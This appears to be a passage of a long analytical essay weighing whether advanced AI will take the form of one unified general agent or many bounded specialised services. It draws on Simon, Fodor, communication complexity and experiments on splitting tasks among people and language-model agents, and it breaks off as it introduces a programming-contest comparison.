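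Nobody has proved that repeated squaring, or any other problem that computers can solve efficiently, is inherently sequential. The best evidence that some of these problems are comes from the P-complete problems, such as computing the output of a given circuit. If anyone found a highly parallel method for one P-complete problem, with a number of sequential steps that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, then every efficiently solvable problem would have one. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

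When some steps of a task must happen in order, extra workers can save only a limited amount of time. If one hour of a ten-hour job has to happen in sequence, a hundred workers can cut the job to about an hour and five minutes, but even a million can't get it below an hour.

But a fixed order doesn't mean that one worker must do every step. A different person could have done each squaring in Rivest's puzzle, as long as each passed a 600-digit number to the next. Bounded services could also work in sequence, each leaving instructions for the next, like the planner and executor in Shah's example. Order is therefore a weak reason to expect a unified agent unless each worker also has to pass on a lot of context.

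### Parts that need the same information

In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced a way to measure how much two workers have to tell each other when each holds half of the data. The measure is the number of bits they must exchange to answer a question about all of it.

Suppose two writers each draft half of an essay that might discuss any of a million claims. One lists the claims her half asserts, and the other lists the claims his half denies. The essay contradicts itself if any claim is on both lists. Each list can be written as a million yes-or-no answers, or a million bits. In the worst case, the writers have to exchange about that many bits to find out whether the lists overlap, so one of them might as well send the whole list. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved in 1987 that the number of bits needed still grows in proportion to the number of possible claims,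 even if the writers choose their messages partly at random and accept a small chance of error.

The writers can much more easily check that they are working from the same brief. If the brief is a million bits long, they can treat it as a single number. The first writer picks a random prime below 2³¹, divides her number by it, and sends the prime and the remainder, which takes 62 bits. The second divides his own number by the same prime and compares the remainders. They always match if the briefs are identical, and otherwise match only if the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference has fewer than a million prime factors, and there are about 105 million primes below 2³¹, so the chance of a false match is below 1 per cent.

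| Question about n bits on each side | Bits exchanged without randomness | Bits exchanged with randomness and a small chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Are the two sides identical? | About n | About log n |
| Do the two lists overlap? | About n | About n |

How well work divides therefore depends on the question being answered as well as on how much information each worker holds. Checking that two halves of an essay are consistent can take a lot of effort even when checking that they started from the same instructions takes almost none.

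These results cover the worst case. If each half of the essay made only ten claims, one writer could send her whole list in 200 bits. People also take much longer than machines to send a million bits. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits per second, so the writers would have to talk for about seven hours. An ordinary gigabit connection carries a million bits in a thousandth of a second.

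Ngo's difficulty may therefore be partly specific to human conversation. Machines still have to process what they receive, though, and ten services that each read the same 100-page file do ten times as much reading as one service would. Ngo also relied on background knowledge that he could not easily have written down. Two copies of the same model avoid much of that problem because they share everything they learned in training. But copies of one general system are closer to what Ngo predicts than to Drexler's specialised services.

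### Boundaries that nobody knows in advance

Suppose an engineer can find a fault by running ten yes-or-no tests in sequence, where each result determines which test to run next. A manager who assigned all the tests before seeing any results would have to cover every possible path, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 tests. In Rivest's puzzle, the steps are fixed and known to everyone from the start, whereas the engineer learns her next step only by finishing the last one.

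Boundaries can also exist without being visible. Simon's grid shows neat blocks because he listed the cubicles room by room. Someone with thermometers in 1,000 unlabelled cubicles would have 499,500 pairs to compare. The easiest way to find the rooms would be to wait a few hours and see which temperatures converged.

An orchestrator can cope with this by assigning one piece of work, reading the result and then deciding what to assign next. It then needs ten tests, as the engineer does. So when the boundaries are unknown, a fixed plan is wasteful, but the work can still be divided along the way. The orchestrator then has the difficult job of understanding each result well enough to see what it implies for the rest of the work. For Ngo's essay, it would have to notice that two objections were really the same, which is a large part of the intellectual work. This supports his view that the orchestrator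 would need a broad understanding of the world.

### Parts that nobody can judge alone

Simon asks how long it would take to open a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly should expect to go through about half of them, or 50 billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, she can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 tries, because she can tell that one dial is right while the others are still wrong. With the clicks, ten burglars could take a dial each. Without them, they could only share out the combinations, and each would still have five billion billion to try.

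His better-known example concerns two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of them into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

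If p is the chance of an interruption while adding any one part, a watchmaker who has to add n parts in an unbroken run will need, on average, this many additions:

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

With p at 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.32 million additions for each watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten parts (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch). Each takes about 10.6 additions, for a total of 1,174, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000 times because he counted only five additions for each of Hora's attempts. Five is the average loss from an interruption, but nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

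| Chance of interruption per part | Additions for Tempus | Additions for Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,320,000 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

Hora's method takes 1,110 additions per watch instead of 1,000, so Tempus is slightly faster when interruptions are very rare. If we treat an interruption as a mistake that ruins unfinished work, the advantage of stable parts shrinks as workers become more reliable. An AI system that rarely makes mistakes over a long job therefore has less need to divide it to protect unfinished work.

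Hora also needs a watch he can build from stable parts. In problem solving, Simon says, the equivalent of a stable subassembly is a partial result that someone can recognise as progress. A mathematician who has proved a lemma can keep it even if the rest of the proof fails. A well-written paragraph is less secure, because a change in the essay's argument may make it useless.

Tests of separate parts can also mislead. Suppose a carmaker has an old and a new design for the engine, and an old and a new design for the gearbox. A car with both old designs scores 8, one with both new designs scores 10, and one that mixes old and new scores 2. The engine team and the gearbox team each test their new design with the other team's old one, see the score fall from 8 to 2, and keep their old design. They could reach 10 only by changing both designs together.

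Dosi and Marengo (2005), in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, studied this difficulty in a model of trial and error. They found that when the elements of a design depend strongly on each other, a decentralised organisation is unlikely ever to generate the best design, and later selection cannot choose a design that was never generated. But they also found that nearly decomposable structures generally reach good solutions faster.

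Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2007) found a similar trade-off. Finer modules speed up the search but usually leave it stuck with a second-best solution. In their model, organisations that divided the work too finely had an evolutionary advantage in complex, stable environments. In highly volatile environments, modular search was inefficient in the long run, contrary to the usual assumption. Both models are simplified, but they complicate Ngo's prediction about competition. A unified system might be able to find a better solution and still lose to a collection of services that finds an adequate one first.

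### Fodor's argument about belief

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that some human thinking, such as perception, is modular and some is not. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. They still look unequal after you measure them, because the visual system doesn't use what you learned by measuring.

Fodor thought that forming beliefs was different in two ways. The first is that it is isotropic, meaning that a fact from any field may turn out to be relevant. In the late 1970s, the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying a thin layer of clay in Italy from the time when the dinosaurs died out. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found far more than expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but much more common in asteroids,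 so the clay's chemistry became evidence about why the dinosaurs died out. A list of facts relevant to their extinction, drawn up in 1970, would probably not have included it.

Fodor also called belief formation Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. He meant that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs around it. Matching fossils in South America and Africa persuaded few geologists in the 1920s that the continents had moved, because nobody could explain how continents could move. In the 1960s, studies of the sea floor supplied a plausible mechanism, and the same fossils became much more convincing.

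If Fodor is right, nobody can decide in advance what information each part of an inquiry needs, or judge one conclusion without the others. He was pessimistic about explaining such thinking and proposed a half-serious law that the more global a mental process is, the less anyone understands it.

Defenders of modular minds have good replies. The philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes a system that can never use certain information from one that can use only a little at a time. Someone choosing a restaurant might draw on almost any fact she knows, but she considers only a few before deciding. A mind made of modules could work like this, using different facts on different occasions without any module searching through all of them. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber adds that modules could compete for the mind's limited resources. Those with the most relevant input would tend to win, which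 would make the whole system flexible.

Another reply is that Fodor used science as his model of individual thinking. A scientific community has thousands of members and can take decades over a question, whereas individuals often miss relevant facts. The Alvarez discovery supports this reply because four people with different training made it together. But they had no fixed interface between geology and physics, and it helped that the physicist was the geologist's father.

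Language models have made Fodor's problem look less mysterious. In a standard transformer, the design behind most of them, each token can draw on every earlier token in the context, so nobody has to sort the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones beforehand. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, from about half a million pairs of tokens in a text of 1,000 tokens to about 5 billion in one of 100,000. This gives Ngo's argument some support on unity, because one system reads everything, but none on goals, because a system can weigh all its beliefs together and still only answer questions.

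### Drexler's biomedical example

Drexler published his report before Ngo's comments, so it isn't a direct reply to them, but it does contain an answer. People already divide most difficult work, including research. Drexler discusses biomedical research because other writers had used it to illustrate a danger. They imagined a superintelligent system that sets out to cure cancer and steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments. That story treats the cure as one task for one system, whereas Drexler breaks the work into many jobs:

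- Research: developing techniques, running experiments and modelling biological systems.
- Direction: allocating money and managing projects, with criticism from reviewers and competitors.
- Clinical practice: choosing and providing treatment, which involves patients, doctors and health services.
- Oversight: the work of regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups.

He expects many different AI systems to automate the technical and managerial jobs step by step. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for a generic system to learn.

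Drexler's explanation resembles Simon's. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend on each other very little, so people can learn and practise them in parallel. Coordinating them takes little of the knowledge each requires. Drexler argues that merging their daily work would bring little benefit even without the human limits on communication.

Drug development has all four obstacles, and organisations have found ways to work around most of them. Small safety trials have to come before large ones, but different teams can run them. A chemist needs to know what the drug should do and which side effects are acceptable, but doesn't need the company's accounts. The boundaries between tasks can also move. When Pfizer was testing sildenafil for angina in the early 1990s, volunteers reported erections. The drug became Viagra because someone realised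 that a side effect in one project could be the purpose of another.

Judging the parts is much harder. A compound can work well in a dish and in mice and still fail in people, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Drug companies get signs of partial progress, like the clicks of Simon's safe, but those signs are often wrong.

The success of these organisations shows that people can divide such work, but not how much they lose by doing so. Drexler acknowledges that people have to specialise because they learn slowly and there is so much to know. Developers might lose more than they gained by splitting an AI system that was already competent in both chemistry and medicine. To find out, researchers have to compare divided and undivided systems on the same tasks.

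Ngo and Drexler may both be right about tasks of different sizes. Biomedical research consists of large blocks with fairly weak links between them, while Ngo's example of writing an essay about someone's ideas within a week falls inside one block. This is only a limited problem for Drexler, because one service can do a whole block, and the essay is a bounded task even if only one worker can do it well. Ngo's premise seriously weakens Drexler's model only if some valuable tasks are blocks so large that a service would need most human abilities and a long time to do one of them. Running a company for ten years might be an example. Drexler would presumably divide that into yearly plans, separate decisions and routine operations, and whether the company would suffer depends on how much the work on each part requires knowledge of the others.

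### Modules that people don't have to understand

Ngo accepts modules as long as people don't have to specify or understand them. He argues in *Comments on CAIS* that people aren't clever enough to understand how the best cognitive structures work, so a system limited to modules they understood would compete very poorly with one that learned its own structure. Simon similarly worried that complex systems without a clear hierarchy may escape our understanding.

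One of Drexler's examples fits this qualification at least as well as it fits his own view. In a 2017 translation system, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The networks began with the same design and developed different specialities during training. Drexler takes this as evidence that even seemingly indivisible tasks lead to a division of labour. But the developers didn't assign the specialities, and Drexler describes them as peculiar.

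Ngo applies the same test to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A person answers a hard question with help from many copies of an AI system, each of which works on a subquestion. Developers then train a new system to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process with that system. Ngo thinks his argument probably counts against this proposal too, but less strongly, because the proposal allows many layers of division that people can't follow, as long as the process ends in subtasks that people can do.

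Learned modules face the same limits on depth and communication as designed ones, because those limits depend on the number of steps and bits, regardless of who chose the interface. Learning can help more when nobody knows the right boundaries or can judge a part alone. In end-to-end training, developers calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error in the final result, rather like adding a click to every dial on Simon's safe. If they train each service separately for a known task, that signal doesn't pass between services, and people have to decide what the services should exchange and what counts as good work in each.

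## Experiments on splitting complex tasks

Researchers have tried to compare divided and undivided work on a small scale, first with people and then with language models. The results vary greatly by task and depend heavily on who decided how to divide the work.

### People who see only one piece

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve complex intellectual problems by repeatedly breaking them into self-contained pieces. A piece is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing what it is for. Someone working on one piece of a physics problem doesn't need to know that physics is involved. Ordinary companies don't divide work this way. An engineer who designs a battery, for example, knows that it will go into a car.

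The hypothesis matters for proposals such as Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AI systems on work split into smaller parts. Developers can easily record what thousands of people do in ten minutes, but not what they would do in ten years. If almost any task can be done by combining short pieces of work, ten-minute examples may be enough to train a very capable system. If not, systems trained differently will probably outperform those built this way.

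Ought, an AI alignment research non-profit, tried a loose version of this with programmers in the autumn of 2018. They worked on puzzles from the website Project Euler that require both mathematics and code. One puzzle was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a puzzle, then passed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the puzzle. The organisers thought that one programmer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes.

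The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. In one chain of 41 people, a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled spending a whole shift reading a ten-page document. That participant made the most progress when the previous player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

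This is weaker evidence against factored cognition than it sounds, because the volunteers spent only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Many puzzles therefore got no more time than one person might have needed. The players were also new to this way of working, and the organisers didn't rigorously compare them with people working alone. The organisers concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay. Each player could also see the whole puzzle and everyone's notes, so the relay divided the working time more than the task itself.

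Ought (2020) then tried a stricter division, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims, each with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the case. Each judge estimated how likely a single step, such as one smaller claim with its quotations, was to be true. The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

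Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the pass mark after seeing the data, and the result depended heavily on that choice. With another reasonable pass mark, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and the two-level arguments didn't clearly beat simpler ones with a single level.

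The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made the claim look plausible. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but the clues were spread across the text and didn't fit into a short quotation. This is a small example of the shared-context problem in Ngo's essay, though it was partly due to the 200-character limit on opposing quotations, and a higher limit might have fixed it.

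Ought also acknowledged that the experts who wrote the claims worked there, knew the experiment's purpose, and had been told to choose claims that suited a two-level argument. They had read the whole review before dividing up the case. The experiment therefore tested whether people can check a division that someone else has made, which is easier than finding one.

### A million steps without a mistake

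Requiring every step to pass is risky because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If judges accept each sound step 80 per cent of the time, they accept a sound four-step argument only 41 per cent of the time. A worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get round this. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models of the time, working alone and without running code, usually failed beyond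 five or six disks.

MAKER gives each move to a fresh copy of a small language model. The copy sees the position of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy, and it returns the next move and the new position. Several copies answer the same question, and an answer wins when it is k votes ahead of every other answer. If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, the right move wins with probability

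$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

To solve the puzzle, the right move has to win 1,048,575 times in a row. The chances of that are as follows.

| Accuracy of one copy on one move | No voting | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 0 | About 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | About 0 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

Without voting, even a copy that is 99.9 per cent accurate on each move has a chance of success below 1 in 10^455. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes makes success nearly certain and takes only about three times as many calls to the model. Meyerson and colleagues used this rule, and the system made every move correctly.

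Voting works well here because the pieces are tiny. If each copy had to make 1,000 moves and the team voted on whole sequences, 99 per cent accuracy per move would make only about one sequence in 23,000 entirely right. The team would then need a huge number of answers to get even two correct ones that matched.

The formula also assumes that different copies make mistakes independently. If a position confused the model so badly that most copies gave the same wrong move, more votes would only confirm the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were often signs of confusion. They ran a trial of 10,000 moves twice, and no single move was wrong in both runs. One move in the full run still took 18 rounds of voting. Ought's judges did make correlated mistakes. Several people judged each step, but they tended to overlook the same missing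 evidence, and averaging their opinions couldn't supply it.

MAKER is good evidence for part of Drexler's view. The system carried out a plan of more than a million steps, although each copy of the model considered only its own move. A long task therefore doesn't always need a model that plans far ahead.

But Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied both the division and the strategy, to separate the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to find one. The puzzle has only one of the obstacles in the previous section, a fixed order of steps. A line of text describes its state completely, every move has one right answer, and a short computer program could solve it perfectly. Ngo's essay about Drexler had none of these features, and three people writing its next paragraph would each have written a different one.

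### One agent against a team

A fairer test of Ngo's premise would use less tidy tasks and give the same resources to a team and to a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to do this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and five arrangements:

- Single: one agent does all the work and keeps one continuous record of it.
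- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator gives work to three agents and checks their results, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other some messages.

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. All the arrangements had the same tools and prompts and, according to Kim and colleagues, the same computing budget. The table shows average success rates across the models, with changes relative to the single agent.

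| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +80.8% | +57%, independent |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | +9.2% | −35%, independent |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | +5.6% | −11%, independent |
| Computer administration (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +1.7% | −19.2%, centralised |
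| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −2.1% | −14.9%, independent |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −39.1% | −70.0%, independent |

Teams did much better than single agents at finance and much worse at crafting. On the other four benchmarks, the best team scored within 10 per cent of the single agent, though some of the other teams did much worse. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the scores slightly biases the comparison in favour of teams. Over all six benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and decentralised teams 47.7 per cent.

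The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. On a financial question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and reached its limit before it had looked widely enough. In a centralised team, one agent studied news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third considered the effect on operations. Each could do useful work without waiting for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

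One Minecraft task was to make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in the right places and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked a stock of materials that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. The team used much of its budget on messages about this three-step task.

This supports Ngo's view that some tasks suffer from division, but it is a weak argument against services. A single bounded service could make the wall, and an orchestrator with good judgement would not split a three-step job among three workers. The result mainly shows the harm in dividing work by habit.

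Kim and colleagues conclude that a team's success depends on whether the task has parts that agents can do in parallel, rather than on how complex it is. They gave finance and crafting almost the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42, yet teams did well at finance and badly at crafting. The conclusion is plausible, but the scores are poor evidence for it because they are based partly on how well the teams performed.

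### Where the effort goes

Coordination takes time that agents could have spent on the task. Kim and colleagues counted turns, or rounds of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, an independent team 11.4, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. A curve fitted to these averages implies that doubling a team from three agents to six would nearly triple the number of turns. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent could use about 670 per turn and the hybrid team only about 110.

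The budgets may not have been equal in practice. Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. But they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, even though the two succeeded almost equally often. That is possible only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. If they did, the teams' losses are worse than they appear, and their gains in finance are less impressive.

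Errors can also spread from one agent to another. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents 53 per cent, so failure was only about 1.2 times as common in independent teams. These teams were also at an unusual disadvantage because nothing compared their agents' answers, whereas MAKER depends on such comparisons.

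An orchestrator that checks results seems to help. Single agents overlooked information from earlier in the task at rates of 16 to 25 per cent, depending on the setting, compared with 8 per cent for centralised teams. This is surprising if a single agent's main advantage is having everything in one place. The agent may stop noticing a fact in a long record, and an orchestrator that has to summarise the work may recover it. Hybrid teams had more misunderstandings and conflicts between agents, at a rate of 12 per cent compared with 2 per cent for centralised teams.

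### Whether better models still gain from a team

Kim and colleagues regard diminishing returns as their firmest result. They estimate that once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks, adding agents tends to reduce performance. In software repair, GPT-5-nano scored 5 per cent alone and 35 per cent in its best team, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70 per cent alone and 55 per cent in its best team. If this pattern holds, it supports Ngo's argument, because teams would lose their advantage as individual models improve.

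The evidence is weaker than it looks because each of those software scores comes from 20 tasks and could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce part of the pattern, since a single agent is likely to look better than its team if its score was lucky and worse if it was unlucky.

The statistical analysis has a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and the arrangement. One term reflects the unsurprising tendency of all arrangements to do better where a single agent does well. Another tests the claim about diminishing returns, that extra agents help less where a single agent does well. Only the first term remains statistically significant under both of their stricter tests. The second has a p-value of 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, once they allow for the tendency of results from the same benchmark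 to resemble each other.

The formula also explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in success on combinations held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of overhead, messages and errors add very little. Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement a single value for each of these measures, the same on every benchmark, so they had to separate the effects of five measures using only five arrangements. On four benchmarks, overhead seemed to do significantly more harm when a task involved many tools, but when all six were included, the effect was much smaller and no longer significant.

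The formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the held-back combinations, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But for the newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it recommended hybrid teams for web research, and other teams did better each time.

The benefit of teams doesn't decline consistently among those newer models either. GPT-5.2 gained little from a team, rising from 45 to 48 per cent, but Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 to 50 per cent. We can reasonably expect teams to help less when a single agent has little room for improvement. It is still unclear whether they help less with better models in general, because people also give better models harder tasks.

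### Better division or more spending

Companies often use teams of agents without holding them to the same budget as a single agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the engineering behind a product that searches many sources and writes a report. Claude Opus 4 coordinated the work, and copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 did the searching. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, this system did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone in Anthropic's internal tests. A language model marked the answers. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

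Much of the improvement may therefore have come from using more tokens. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* reports that token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. But a single agent can't always make good use of more tokens, because its record eventually becomes too long. Several agents with separate records can read far more in total. Dividing a task may therefore be worthwhile even if it wastes some effort, as long as the answer is valuable enough to justify the expense.

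ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* says using multiple agents suits research that can be done in parallel parts and is less effective for work whose parts are closely connected, such as coding. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their multi-agent teams improved results most in financial research and made them slightly worse in software repair.

Nobody has found a best team size that applies everywhere. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in tests on building applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. However, total token use kept rising as the team grew, and using fewer tokens per agent doesn't mean building a better application. Kim and colleagues suggest a limit of three or four agents on a fixed budget, but when they varied the team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

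### Why teams of models fail

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley examined records of multi-agent systems at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) says they collected more than 1,600 records from seven systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of the failures came from how people had specified the system, 37 per cent from poor coordination between agents and 21 per cent from inadequate checking.

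Cemri and colleagues argued that better models wouldn't solve all of this, because even a group of very capable people can fail if their organisation is badly designed. An earlier version of the study also tried clearer roles and better orchestration as remedies, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these were not enough by themselves.

These proportions don't show whether teams fail more often than single agents, because they cover only failures in teams. Many of those failures, such as ignoring an instruction, repeating a step or stopping too early, could also happen to an agent working alone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents and put 32.3 per cent of the failures under poor coordination. The largest part, 13.2 percentage points, came from agents whose actions contradicted their own reasoning. Withholding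 information from another agent and ignoring another agent's contribution, which clearly require a second agent, together made up 2.7 points.

Some failures come from working in a group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to agree on a probability. In one case, they criticised each other's estimates until they dropped a minority view that was correct. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Human committees make both mistakes too. Losing the correct view in discussion is not necessarily worse than working alone, because a single agent might never have considered it.

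Other failures will probably matter less as models improve. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system that first recruits a team by listing its members in a fixed format. When the system used a fairly small model, formatting mistakes caused 57 per cent of its failures on a set of mathematics problems. These mistakes are weak evidence about whether the mathematics itself was hard to divide, and newer models follow formatting instructions much more reliably.

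### Copies of one general model

Nearly all the workers in these experiments were copies of one general model. An agent that reads company filings and an agent that follows the news may have different instructions, but either could do the other's job. The experiments therefore test divided work but provide much less evidence about Drexler's specialised services.

Using copies of one model could bias the results in either direction. The copies benefit from shared background knowledge, but they also share blind spots, and none has a special skill that would make up for the extra work of coordination. If a service trained only to read company accounts were much better at it than a general model, a way of dividing the task that fails in these tests might succeed.

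Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research, though all the members were still general models. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. In the worst case, a team of GPT-5 agents directed by a Gemini orchestrator scored 17 per cent. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored about 2 points higher than uniform ones.

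The mixed teams are also relevant to Ngo's claim that an orchestrator needs a very broad understanding. Within each company's range of models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by 2 to 5 percentage points. On 100 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance, and strong workers may be able to correct a poor plan when the job is short. None of these tests addressed the separate question of what an orchestrator might want.

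The tasks were also much smaller than the ones Ngo and Drexler disagree about. An expert needs 15 to 30 minutes to answer one of the financial questions. These teams mostly divided work that one specialist could finish in an afternoon, whereas Drexler's biomedical example separates chemistry from clinical trials and finance. It would take a far longer experiment to test Ngo's worry about a company that needs the same strategic understanding for years.

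## One general model or many specialised ones

Besides the difficulty of dividing tasks, Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* gives two reasons to expect one general system rather than many specialised ones: learned structure works better than structure people design, and shared faculties make a single system more efficient. Either claim could be true without the other, since a chess program can learn all its skills from training and still play only chess, and a general model can follow a procedure that engineers wrote line by line.

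### What an interface throws away

Suppose a company translates phone calls with one service that turns speech into text and another that translates the text. A caller says a number that could be "fifteen" or "fifty". Based on the sound alone, "fifteen" has a 55 per cent chance of being right, so the first service writes "fifteen". The rest of the conversation makes "fifty" nine times as likely as "fifteen", but the transcript doesn't show that the number was uncertain, so the second service translates the wrong one. A system that used both kinds of evidence would weigh 55 × 1 against 45 × 9 and choose "fifty" with 88 per cent confidence.

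A later stage can't recover information that an earlier stage has dropped. Engineers could make the earlier stage pass on its probabilities too. But tone of voice and hesitation may also matter, and the engineers have to think of each of these in advance. With end-to-end training they don't have to, because if some detail of the sound improves the final translation, training strengthens the connections that carry it.

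Training the stages separately can also give them the wrong targets. Developers often score a transcript by counting word errors, so a missing "um" counts as much as a missing "not". Omitting "not" harms the translation far more, but the transcription service's training doesn't reflect that difference.

One advantage of a narrow interface is that people can read a transcript. Drexler wants services to communicate through clearly defined channels so that people can work out what each service could know and monitor what it does. This becomes harder as the channels carry more information.

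### The bitter lesson

Ngo's first claim is a special case of a pattern that Sutton (2019) found in 70 years of AI research and described in *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes the system. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

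Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, a calculation that costs $1 million today will cost about $31,000 in ten years. Search and learning can use the extra computation, whereas a list of expert rules doesn't improve when the computer gets faster.

The history is less clear-cut than the lesson. The 1997 chess program also contained a lot of chess knowledge, which its makers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Sutton himself notes that modern vision systems still use convolution, which means looking for the same pattern everywhere in an image, and people supplied that idea. The winning systems he cites were also narrow. The chess program, for example, could only play chess. The lesson is therefore good evidence for learned structure but little evidence about whether one system should do every task.

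### Hand-built strategies in programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a model that had a hand-built strategy with a later model that did not. The test was the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils with six problems, each divided into several subtasks, and a maximum score of 600 points.

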